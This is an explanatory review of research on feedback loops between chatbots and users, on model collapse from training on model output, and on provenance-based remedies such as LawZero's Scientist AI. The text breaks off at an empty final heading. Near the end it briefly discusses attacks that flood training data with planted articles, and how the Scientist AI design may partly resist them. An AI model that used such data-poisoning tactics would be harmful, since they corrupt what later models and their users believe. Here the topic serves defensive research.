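The second test used the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. If new versions had learned from recent users and were reinforcing their ideas, diversity should have started to fall faster, or rise more slowly, after each switch. Most other influences on diversity change gradually, so an abrupt change in the trend on that date would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downward at all three switches. Results on other measures were mostly similar for two of the switches but mixed for the third, an update to GPT-3.5.

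Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users and ran a regression that controlled for factors such as time and language. Model updates were associated with lower diversity in all six versions of the regression, but the association was statistically significant in only two. It was just short of significant for the main measure ($p = 0.07$). Because the six versions use overlapping data, their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate findings would be.

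A change in who used the website could explain some of the aggregate results. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that individuals changed their habits very little. Population-wide trends were about three times as large, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. They also found that a later, larger release of WildChat contained unusually many expert users, so results based on it may not apply to ordinary users.

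Using the same data, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) found in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* that most users settled into fixed ways of phrasing requests within a few conversations, but those who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 started experimenting again. This renewed experimentation only partly conflicts with the lock-in results, because it involves wording rather than ideas and followed a move to a different model, not an update.

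Even a solid link between model updates and diversity would leave the main claim untested. A new version can change what people write about because it is better at some tasks, even if it learned nothing from earlier users. People's ideas can also become less diverse because they are converging on the truth. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and call for randomised experiments, such as one using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on the whole loop, or a direct replication of the WildChat analysis.

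### If trust can change

In the theory, lock-in depends on trust staying high. Qiu and colleagues prove that it still occurs when trust varies between users and over time, as long as the changes are slow and the combined product stays clearly above 1. But people may trust a chatbot less once they notice that it contradicts their own experience.

If the product fell from 1.1 to 0.9, old claims would lose a tenth of their weight on each round trip, and beliefs would start moving towards the truth, but slowly. After 100 round trips at 1.1, the weight of the earliest claims would have grown about 14,000-fold, and undoing this would take about 90 round trips at 0.9.

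Trust may also fall as the number of users grows. With millions of users, the threshold seems easy to cross only if the chatbot adds up their claims. If it averages them, its trust in each user is $1/(N-1)$, and the product is $\lambda_2$. Lock-in would then require users to give the summary more weight than its reported evidence supports. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to scale down trust as groups grow, so a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. The drawback of averaging is that the summary would report no more evidence than one user has, even if it drew on thousands of independent measurements.

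### If users and models discount shared evidence

The loop would not inflate confidence if Ann could remove her own measurement from the summary before adding it to her belief. People are bad at this kind of correction, as Enke and Zimmermann's experiment showed, and they can't tell from a chatbot's answer which parts of it came from them.

Models can learn not to count a relayed observation as new evidence when the prompt states where each report came from. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models to keep their answers the same when a report passed on an earlier observation and to update them when it contained a new one. After eight relayed reports, these models' answers had drifted about 90% less than they did with ordinary training on the same cases.

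They also simulated a loop in which the more confident the model was, the more of its own reports came back to it through users. The training reduced three measures of error by 65% to 91%. But the simulated users followed a fixed rule, and the information about where reports came from was always correct. In real life, opinions that people get from a chatbot aren't labeled as such.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) show in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* that a simpler remedy, telling a model to count each source once, can backfire. They gave four models three reports from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt stated how strongly errors were correlated among reports from the same source. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, about 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, and one if the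 reports are copies.

When the reports' errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right answers without the instruction. When given the instruction, they followed it perfectly, and their typical error rose to about 21 percentage points. The instruction improved the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's answers when the reports were copies but made them worse when the reports were independent.

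The chatbot's summary in the lock-in theory falls between these extremes. It repeats Ann's evidence but also contains Ben's, which is new to her. If she ignored the summary, she would avoid counting her own evidence twice, but she would also lose most of what she could learn from other people.

### More than one model, and slower updates

Using several separate chatbots also weakens the loop. With 200 users and trust of 0.1 each way, the product is 2. If four chatbots each serve 50 of those users and learn only from them, each product is 0.5. This works only if the chatbots are separate, but commercial models learn from much of the same web text. People might also trust a chatbot more if it served a smaller group, which would raise the product.

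Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study similar remedies with a different theory, in which each person receives one piece of evidence at the start and then learns only from other people and an AI. The AI's output $a$ and person $i$'s belief $b_i$ change as follows:

$$a_{t+1} = \rho a_t + (1-\rho)\sum_i \alpha_i b_{i,t}$$

$$b_{i,t+1} = (1-\beta_i)\sum_j T_{ij}b_{j,t} + \beta_i a_t$$

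Here $\alpha_i$ is person $i$'s share of the training data, $T_{ij}$ is the weight person $i$ gives person $j$, and $\beta_i$ is how much person $i$ relies on the AI. A high $\rho$ means the AI updates slowly. All the weights are shares that add up to one, so confidence can't grow without limit as it does in the lock-in theory. Everyone always ends up agreeing, and the question is how close their shared belief is to the average of all the original evidence.

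The population has a majority and a minority group, and people mostly listen to their own group. Suppose two-thirds of people are in the majority, and links within a group are five times as likely as links between groups. The majority then has about 76% of the influence on the final belief even without an AI. An AI that learns mainly from the majority worsens this imbalance, and in this example it always does so if the majority supplies more than 80% of the training weight.

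Giving the minority more weight can help, but the right amount depends on how divided the groups are and how much each relies on the AI, and developers rarely know either. Acemoglu and colleagues looked for training weights that would improve on having no AI across a range of these conditions. They prove that in strongly divided populations, essentially no such weights exist if the AI updates too quickly, but a range of weights works if it updates slowly enough. An AI that updates slowly responds to a longer history of beliefs, so it feeds less of its own recent influence back to people. It would also be slower to pass on new evidence, but this drawback doesn't appear in the theory because no new evidence arrives after the start.

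Local AIs, each specialising in one topic, improve learning on every topic compared with having no AI. Replacing them with a single AI for everyone makes learning worse on at least one topic. Both results depend partly on the favourable assumptions that each local AI learns only from the group with first-hand knowledge of its topic, and that this group also relies on it most. Real specialised models would need a way to identify who has such knowledge.

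### Whether people keep checking for themselves

In the theory, lock-in can happen even though users never stop taking their own measurements, because their evidence accumulates at a steady rate while the chatbot's stated confidence grows exponentially. More frequent measurements would make the early average more accurate but wouldn't change the threshold for lock-in. To break an established lock-in, people would need a result they considered decisive regardless of the chatbot's stated confidence. Qiu and colleagues mention that fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without human data could counteract the loop, but their equations don't include either.

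The assumption that people keep measuring may be too optimistic. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar) analyses a theoretical economy in which good advice from AI reduces people's incentive to learn for themselves. If people cut back their own learning readily enough and the advice is accurate enough, the knowledge they share eventually disappears, even though each person still receives good advice. Keeping trust below the lock-in threshold would then help little, because users would have hardly any evidence of their own to contribute.

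## What happens when model output enters the next training set

A chatbot can affect people and models that never interact with it. Someone publishes text the chatbot wrote, a developer collects that text from the web, and a later model learns from it.

### How a minority view can vanish by chance

Suppose 100 texts discuss a question and two of them take a minority view. A model learns these frequencies perfectly and writes 100 new texts, each with a 2% chance of taking that view. The next model learns only from the new texts, writes its own 100, and so on. If a view has share $q$, the chance that none of $M$ new texts contains it is

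$$(1-q)^M$$

Here that is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. Once the view is missing from one generation, it can't come back, because later models never train on it. The chance that it has vanished rises to 28% after two generations, just over half after five, and about 70% after ten.

No step in this process favours the majority. The minority view's share sometimes grows, and its average over many runs stays at 2%. But *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that the process settles only when a single view is left. The minority view has a 2% chance of being the one left, so it eventually disappears in 98% of runs.

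The number of texts that express a view matters more than their share of the training set. If 200 of 10,000 texts expressed the minority view, it would take more than 500 generations for the probability of losing it to reach one half. Chance alone is therefore mainly a risk for views that appear in only a handful of texts.

Minority views disappear much faster if models exaggerate what is common. In the earlier example of judges who favour familiar answers, preference training squared the odds between two equally good answers. If every generation of models squared the odds again, odds of 49 to 1 against the minority view would become 2,401 to 1 after one generation and about 5.8 million to 1 after two.

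### Model collapse and the reply to it

Shumailov and colleagues call this kind of degradation model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses rare content. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (Shumailov et al., 2024) tested what happens when language models train on the output of earlier models. The first model, OPT-125m, a small open model, was trained on Wikipedia articles and then wrote a continuation of each passage. Each later model trained on the previous model's continuations. Later models were worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. They produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell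 only slightly.

The method for generating text searched for highly probable continuations, which probably caused some of the narrowing. The model was also unreliable from the start. Given a passage on English church towers, the version trained on real articles described an 18th-century church dating from the late 19th century. The next generation mentioned a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. Tracing such an error through commercial models would be much harder, because web pages rarely include the name of the model that wrote them and developers don't publish their full training data.

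Developers don't normally throw away their old data, however. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. Later models got worse at predicting the original stories when each model's output replaced the previous data, but they did as well as the first model or better when the output was added to all the earlier data.

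A simple statistical model explains the difference. Suppose each new batch of data adds one unit of random error. If the batch replaces the old data, the errors add up in full. If it joins the old data, the batch in round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the total, so it shifts the estimate by $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ units of squared error. The total can then never exceed

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

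The table compares these two policies with a third, in which developers discard the old data but generate a larger set each round. It gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Training data | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| New output replaces old data | 10 | 100 |
| New output replaces old data, but the set grows | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| New output joins old data | At most 1.55 | At most 1.64 |

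In the example with 100 texts, the minority view could never disappear if the old texts were kept. Its share would typically settle within about a percentage point of 2%.

Keeping old data in the training set doesn't protect everything. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models to generate pictures of faces. When new data was added to the old, the models kept the main differences between faces, such as gender, but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. This matters for minority views because rare content can disappear while average error stays low.

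### Where the dispute stands

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions of it in 28 papers. In one experiment on generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called the result collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

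Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic predictions mostly depend on developers deleting their real data, but they take the threat to rare content seriously. Other work is less reassuring about accumulation. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* notes that it can still leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data, which is consistent with the limit of 1.64. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, though this doesn't mean the model gets steadily worse.

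Xie and Hu's 2026 review, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describes collapse as almost impossible to reverse but lists keeping enough real data as a way to prevent it. Researchers largely agree that training only on model output is harmful and that keeping real data limits the damage. How much rare content survives in commercial training sets is still unknown.

Filtering out bad synthetic text can also help. According to *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), whether filtering improves the next model depends partly on the checker's bias. A checker that shares a common misconception would presumably let it through every time.

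### Drifting towards the learner's assumptions

Resampling explains why views disappear, but not which ones tend to prevail. Research on iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output, offers one explanation. In a 2007 proof, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish showed that a chain of learners who follow Bayes' rule ends up reflecting their prior, the probabilities they gave each hypothesis before seeing any data. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) builds on this proof.

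Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and every learner starts out 70% sure that it favours heads. In fact it favours tails. The first learner sees one real toss, updates its beliefs, and picks one of the two hypotheses at random, weighted by their updated probabilities. It then simulates a toss under that hypothesis and shows the result to the next learner, who does the same. The chance that a learner picks "favours heads" is 48% for the first, 63% for the second and 68% for the third. With more learners, it approaches the initial 70%, regardless of the real coin's bias.

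The chain settles at the prior for the same reason that a sycophantic chatbot left its users' average confidence unchanged. Once learners adopt each hypothesis with its prior probability, the tosses they invent lead the next learner to do the same. If every learner also saw a real toss, the actual coin would still have some influence on what they believed.

A language model has no explicit prior, but its design and earlier training play a similar role. Guo and colleagues tested two models of about 7 billion parameters over ten generations, each time fine-tuning a fresh copy of the same base model on 50,000 passages from the previous generation. Rare linguistic forms disappeared before common ones. The match between sentence structure and meaning improved for three generations, then fell below its starting level. It held up when the researchers kept only passages that scored well on tests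 of how clearly they conveyed information, but not when they discarded passages at random. These results concern language structure, so they don't show which factual claims would survive.

Transmission chain experiments come closer to this question because the model reworks its own output. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT to summarize a story, then to summarize its own summary, for three steps in total. Across five experiments, it was more likely to keep details that were negative, threatening, about social relationships or consistent with gender stereotypes, as people are. One story included ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft. The summaries mostly presented these details as negative.

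Most of the change happened in the first summary, so a single rewrite can slant a story. The experiments used few stories and a model from January 2023, and newer models may keep different details.

### How much of the web models now write

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages with at least 500 characters of text contained text a model had written or edited. They ran detection software on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive widely used for training, and corrected for the software's errors. The share has risen by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with under five points a year in the two years before.

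The estimate was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. It was about 6% on .edu and .gov sites and 30% on .com sites. Sites that other important sites link to also had less model-written text, so a developer who favours such sites would collect less of it.

In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English pages in July 2026. They used one of the same detectors but didn't correct for its errors. The true share for English pages could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

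New pages matter most for future training, because developers already have the old ones. Pew put the AI-generated share of pages published since ChatGPT's release at over a third. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) put the share of new websites at about 35% by mid-2025. All these figures include text that a person wrote and a model edited, so the share of claims that originated with a model is probably lower.

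Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of false statements. Their check covered only about 250 websites and only clearly refutable statements, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. The finding is therefore weak evidence that errors aren't spreading.

### Whether the range of claims is shrinking

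Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured epistemic diversity, the variety of distinct claims about the world in a set of answers. They asked 27 models about 155 topics using 200 differently worded prompts, such as requests for an essay. Software split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. If $p_i$ is the share of claims in group $i$, the diversity score is

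$$D = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

Ten equally common claims score 10. Two claims with shares of 98% and 2% score only 1.1, so losing the rarer one would barely change the score. The score therefore measures overall variety well but is poor at detecting the loss of any one minority view.

Diversity generally rose between models released in late 2022 and those released in 2025, in every family tested except Qwen. This is evidence against steady narrowing, but it doesn't directly test the effect of training on model output, because developers changed much else over those years and newer models may just give more detailed answers.

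Even the most diverse model, GPT-5, scored lower for diversity than the top 40 Google results for each topic (2,621 versus 3,110). Letting models consult search results raised their diversity considerably, but this benefit could shrink if models write more of those pages. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. For five of eight countries, the models' claims about country-specific topics matched English Wikipedia significantly more than Wikipedia in the local language.

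A high score for variety isn't necessarily good, because false claims raise it too. A model that stopped repeating a dozen vaccine myths would score lower.

### Whether several models slow the loss

If one model loses a view, another may still have it. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided the same amount of training text among one, two, four or sixteen copies of a small model. In each round, the copies wrote new text, which the researchers shuffled together and divided again for the next round.

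A single model did best at first because it had the most data, but it deteriorated quickly. Over ten rounds, a group of four models had the best average performance. A group of sixteen started badly because each model had little data to learn from, but the group improved over time. Using several models still helped when a tenth of the data in each round was real.

The experiment measured how well models predicted Wikipedia text, so it doesn't show that more distinct claims survived. Its models also started with separate data, which commercial models don't, so four competing chatbots may offer much less protection than the four models in the experiment did.

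### Style and opinion in human writing

People can also pick up a model's habits and pass them on in their own writing. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review evidence that writing styles are becoming less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers. Some of that writing probably came from models, so the trend doesn't prove that people have changed how they write. Speech is better evidence. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite a study in which words that ChatGPT favours became abruptly more common in spontaneous speech within two years of its release.

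Dolezal and colleagues found no significant increase in stylistic similarity across the web as AI text became more common, although a modest effect could easily go undetected in 33 months of data.

People can share a style without sharing opinions, and there is less evidence about opinions. Sourati and colleagues cite several studies in which models mostly express mainstream views, but this doesn't show that their users' views are converging. The WildChat analysis doesn't show this either, because people can discuss a narrower range of concepts and still disagree about them.

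Content can also become more alike without any change in opinion. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written or AI-assisted websites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other websites were. But both groups' similarity scores were close to zero, and some of the difference may come from AI text being more common on certain subjects.

*AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) found that AI rewrites increased variety where news coverage was fairly uniform and reduced it where coverage was already varied. But rewrites by DeepSeek-V3.2 left out names, such as those of people and organisations, more than twice as often as human adaptations did. When a rewrite omits the name of its source, it is harder for readers and later models to tell that two different-looking articles rely on the same evidence.

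## Training models to take account of who said what

Keeping old data and using several models can slow the loss of minority views, but neither changes how pretraining treats a copied claim. Some proposals change this by altering what a model learns from each document. They apply earlier than Schuster and colleagues' remedy for repeated tables, which trains an existing model to ignore copies in its prompt.

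### Removing and reweighting copies

Developers usually find near-copies by comparing short runs of words. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of five-word runs in two documents, a common measure of similarity is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

When $J$ is above a chosen threshold, the software keeps only one of the two. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Katherine Lee, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Models trained on the deduplicated data recited memorised text about a tenth as often as models trained on the original.

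This method misses reworded claims. "Eating chocolate improves memory, a new study has found" and "Chocolate boosts recall, according to researchers" share no five-word run, so $J$ is zero. Suppose 40 of the hundred articles copied from one study are identical reprints. Removing 39 of them leaves 61 articles for the claim and three against, so the claim's share falls only from 97% to 95%.

Software could instead merge all documents that make the same claim, whatever their wording. But it would also merge the three dissenting articles, which report separate studies. With one article left on each side, the model would learn a probability of 50%, although the studies justify 10%.

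Reweighting keeps every document but makes some count for more. OpenAI sampled GPT-3's sources unevenly, so the model trained on the Wikipedia text 3.4 times on average and on less than half of the filtered web crawl. With reweighting, training pushes the model to give each answer in proportion to its weighted share of the text instead of its raw share.

Ideal weights would keep copies from outweighing independent studies, but they still would not give the right probability. If a developer knew which articles were copies and gave all hundred a combined weight of one, the claim would have a quarter of the total weight, or 25%. The correct figure is 10%, because Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood ratios, while training only adds up weights. With ten independent studies for a claim and thirty against, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, the claim's share of the weight would still be 25%, but the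 odds against it would be about 3.5 billion to 1.

### Labelling text with its source

A developer can also put a document's web address before its text. The model then learns what each kind of site tends to publish, and no longer has to infer the source from the style.

Tianyu Gao, Alexander Wettig and colleagues tested this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), with models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters. They left the web addresses out of the last part of training so that the models would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the benchmark scores of an ordinarily trained one while using 33% less data. Putting "wikipedia.org" in front of a prompt made harmful output less common, and an invented address, "factquizmaster.com", improved answers to common-knowledge questions.

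The invented address had no record of accuracy, so the model must have responded to what the name suggested. That is useful for steering a model but a poor basis for trust, since anyone can register a reliable-sounding name. Labels also don't show when sources repeat the same evidence. A model can learn that news sites mostly assert the claim and journals mostly deny it without learning that the news sites all relied on one study. When a user's question comes with no address, the model has to blend the sources again.

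### Learning which source to believe

A model trained on text with source labels might learn on its own which sources are worth believing. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments from 2023 that tested this with two made-up sources.

They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with meaningless strings, or aliases. The training text contained questions and answers about the aliases, such as what "xyz" did for a living. It also contained definitions of who the aliases stood for, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Each definition began with a tag that marked its source, in this case "qwerty". Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and those with the other never did.

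In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions about them. A third of the definitions had the reliable tag, a third had the unreliable tag, and a third had a new tag, as a baseline. The researchers then tested the model with questions about these people, and it did better on aliases defined with the reliable tag than on those defined with the unreliable one. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for learning more from the reliable source, and it predicted the text of all the definitions equally well.

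The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. It first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. For reasons that remain unexplained, when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable tag. The result reversed when they combined the two stages of training.

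"Reliable" in this experiment means useful for predicting other training text. The questions and answers happened to be true, so the text that was useful for prediction was also accurate. On the web, a site whose false story is repeated by a hundred others is also very useful for predicting other text, and a model could learn to treat it as reliable for that reason. Nobody seems to have tested since then whether a large model, pretrained on real labelled text, is more likely to treat new claims as true when they come from more accurate sites. Ashkinaze and colleagues' finding that finished models barely distinguish between news outlets suggests that ordinary pretraining doesn't teach this well.

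### Recording claims as things people said

A more radical proposal is to stop training models to continue human text. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory of a system called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build it. The central part of Scientist AI, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

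Before training, software converts all source material into two kinds of record. A factual observation reports a direct measurement, the output of a computer program or a proven result. A communication act reports that someone said something, with the source, place and date. The software treats nearly all ordinary text as communication acts. One of the paper's examples is a 2025 statement from the Flat Earth Society that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The record is true because it states only that the society wrote this.

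Recording who said what removes the contradiction between documents. "A newspaper wrote that the claim is true" and "a journal wrote that it is false" can both be correct, so the model does not have to split its probability between them. Whether the claim is true becomes a separate question, which the model never observes directly and has to infer from who said what. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, opening a question with "I believe" would not sway the Predictor, because it would treat those words only as a fact about the user.

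To estimate an unknown, the system looks for explanations of the records. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for them, and the Predictor judges how probable each one is. If $R$ stands for the records and $z$ for a possible explanation, the probability of a claim $x$ is

$$P(x \mid R) = \sum_z P(x \mid z, R)\,P(z \mid R)$$

There are too many explanations to add up, so the system samples a few and averages the results. When a record reports that someone asserted $x$, the Explainer must include "$x$ is true" among the statements it considers. Training therefore forces the Predictor to estimate whether the claim is true, as well as who will repeat it.

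### What the model must infer about copying

In the copied-study example, the claim is 10% likely if all hundred writers copied, but almost certain if they checked it independently with even modest accuracy. The answer therefore depends on how sure the Predictor is that they copied:

| Probability of copying | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 99% | 11% |

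The agreement is itself evidence of how the writers reached their verdicts. If the claim were true and each writer independently had a 60% chance of getting it right, the chance that all hundred would assert it would be less than one in a billion billion. Copying would easily explain the agreement, but so would great care. If each writer independently had a 99% chance of being right, all hundred would assert a true claim 37% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the writers copied carelessly or checked the claim carefully.

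Details can help show whether writers copied a claim or checked it themselves. Suppose a study's press release misspelled a researcher's name, and that half of the writers who copied the release would repeat the misspelling, but only a tenth of those who checked for themselves would. If ten of twenty articles contain it, the odds that the writers copied rather than checked rise about 27,000-fold. Dates, citations and shared figures work the same way. Many copies then make the copying more obvious instead of making the claim look better supported.

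But this works only if the clues survive. Metales and colleagues' second detector missed most real news articles that shared a source, and a language model can reword a report without repeating its mistakes. When the clues are gone, the Predictor has to rely on what it has learned about how news usually spreads.

The design also doesn't guarantee that the Explainer will propose copying as an explanation. Its rules require the Explainer to consider whether the claim is true, but any other explanations depend on what it has learned. If the only explanation it proposed were that the claim is true, the Predictor would still count a hundred copied articles as independent evidence for the claim.

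The framework accommodates publication bias by treating the choice of which records reach the training set as another unknown. A Predictor could therefore, in principle, learn that journals seldom publish negative results and allow for the missing ones. Flooding the training data with planted articles should also have less effect, because each article is evidence only that somebody published it. Bengio and colleagues expect this to protect partially against such attacks, but they don't rule out attacks that distort the whole training set or fool the conversion software.

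### What they prove and what they assume

Every later step relies on the conversion step, but Bengio and colleagues give only requirements for it, not a finished algorithm. They specify what the records should look like and say the software should treat text as a communication act when in doubt.

Their training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from a given prior and the records. They require a training score that is zero only when the Predictor matches this target. They then prove that, with enough compute, the Predictor will rarely be confident where the ideal reasoner is not. For example, it will rarely assign a claim a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. The proof is short because it assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people ask, which implies that large gaps become rare.

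The paper's longest mathematical argument is about safety. It puts an upper bound on the chance that training produces a Predictor whose errors combine to cause serious harm, provided such Predictors are rare to begin with and training doesn't favour them. The bound has little bearing on whether the Predictor weighs sources well.

None of the theorems implies that the posterior is right about a disputed claim. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest because its answers don't depend on the effects those answers will have, and they accept that it can still be wrong if the data are limited or the prior is bad. In the copied-study example, an ideal reasoner with a strong prior belief that journalists check their facts would confidently give the wrong answer.

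The approach depends mostly on two further assumptions. The first is that the Predictor will interpret a statement such as "$x$ is true" in the ordinary sense. The second is that the best explanations of what people say will usually involve facts about the world. The argument for the second is that one fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can explain what many people in different places say about the compound, which is simpler than explaining each remark separately.

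That argument favours the truth over a hundred unrelated errors. It is weaker against a single error that everyone repeats, because "a ministry invented this and the newspapers reprinted it" also explains many remarks with one cause. Krestnikov's experiments showed the same limit in ordinary training, where most consistent false rules did as well as the truth. The small models in those experiments had no records of who wrote what, so the result isn't a test of Scientist AI, but it does show that preferring simple explanations is not enough to pick out the truth.

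### Can a model learn reliability from testimony?

Nearly all training text outside mathematics and science is testimony, so the Predictor's training data will rarely include confirmed facts about history, politics or people's motives. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor will still be trained to judge such facts, because the Explainer must raise the question of whether each reported claim is true. They also argue that the words will keep their meaning, because the Predictor has to use each sentence consistently across paraphrases, translations, contradictions and whatever measurements exist, and a wrong reading should conflict with at least one of these.

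Where there are few measurements, "$x$ is true" could come to mean "well-informed people would say $x$" without making the Predictor fit the data much worse. Bengio and colleagues accept that these premises need testing, and suggest comparing the Predictor's answers to "$x$" and "someone said $x$", and checking them across paraphrases and languages. A harder test would hide all the measurements in one field during training, leaving only the testimony, and then check how often the Predictor's answers matched the hidden measurements.

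Reliability raises a related problem. The records name their sources so that the Predictor can give more weight to the reliable ones, but it must work out which those are, largely from other testimony. This is less circular than it sounds. Suppose sources A, B and C answer many yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. Let $a_{AB}$ be how often A and B agree, and let $c_{AB} = 2a_{AB} - 1$, with the other pairs defined alike. A's accuracy is then

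$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{c_{AB}\,c_{AC}}{c_{BC}}}\right)$$

If A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%, their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. An answer key is needed only to rule out the other possibility, that they are right just 10%, 20% and 30% of the time.

The method fails when one source copies another. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, B is right 60% of the time, and C copies B. A agrees with each of them 58% of the time, while B and C always agree with each other. The formula then gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for B and C and 58% for A, which is little better than a coin toss.

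So the Predictor has to infer reliability and copying together, and a mistake about one will cause mistakes about the other. Direct measurements help with both, since they show how often a source has been right when someone could check. The Predictor still has to infer whether a good record on measurable questions carries over to other questions, because a newspaper can be accurate about rainfall and unreliable about a war.

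### When the search misses the right explanation

Exact Bayesian reasoning over every possible explanation is impossible. Even 103 articles form 5,253 pairs, and any pair might be linked by copying or a shared source. Bengio and colleagues reply that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computing. Until then, they would leave wide margins for error and have the system decline to answer when it is very uncertain.

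This works if the system can detect its own uncertainty. If none of the sampled explanations involves copying, averaging over them will give a wrong answer with high confidence, and nothing in the average will show that an explanation is missing. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this kind of error to future work. Another drawback is that the system would abstain most often on disputed questions, where people most need help.

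### Who decides what counts as a fact

A system that weighs sources by their record may favour established institutions and be slow to believe an outsider who is right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw a small version of this in a variation of their experiment where each tag was either mostly reliable or mostly unreliable. When the tags were consistent enough, the model absorbed more from wrong definitions with the reliable tag than from correct definitions with the unreliable one, even though the questions and answers in its training text contradicted those wrong definitions.

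Some of this is reasonable, since a good record is evidence, but it entrenches existing beliefs when the record can't change. In Scientist AI the record can change, at least in theory, because the Predictor infers each source's reliability instead of using a fixed rank. Bengio and colleagues add that scientific theories enter as communication acts, so the Predictor need not treat the current consensus as true. It should weigh rival theories by how well they fit direct observations.

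The line between the two kinds of record is fixed. Once the software files something as a factual observation, the Predictor treats it as certain, and no later testimony can lower its probability. If a statistics office published a falsified figure, the Predictor could give it a low probability only if the software had filed it as a communication act.

The published examples don't settle which statements count as fact. The paper classifies "the Earth orbits the Sun" as fact, and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement. Both are true and very well supported, but each is a conclusion scientists drew from many observations, and neither is a single measurement. Whoever writes the conversion rules will decide how many such conclusions the Predictor must always treat as true.

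A strict rule about which records count as fact leaves the Predictor with fewer facts to check its sources against, so it must rely more on agreement among them. Bengio and colleagues prefer a strict rule, with quality checks to catch misfiled records. That seems right for disputed subjects, where wrongly treating a claim as settled would do more damage than doubting it unnecessarily.

This distinction also matters for the feedback loop. When the Predictor's answers lead to new text, a later training set may include that text, but only as a record of who said it. A later Predictor could then discount statements that came from an earlier one, provided the records showed their source.

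### Results so far

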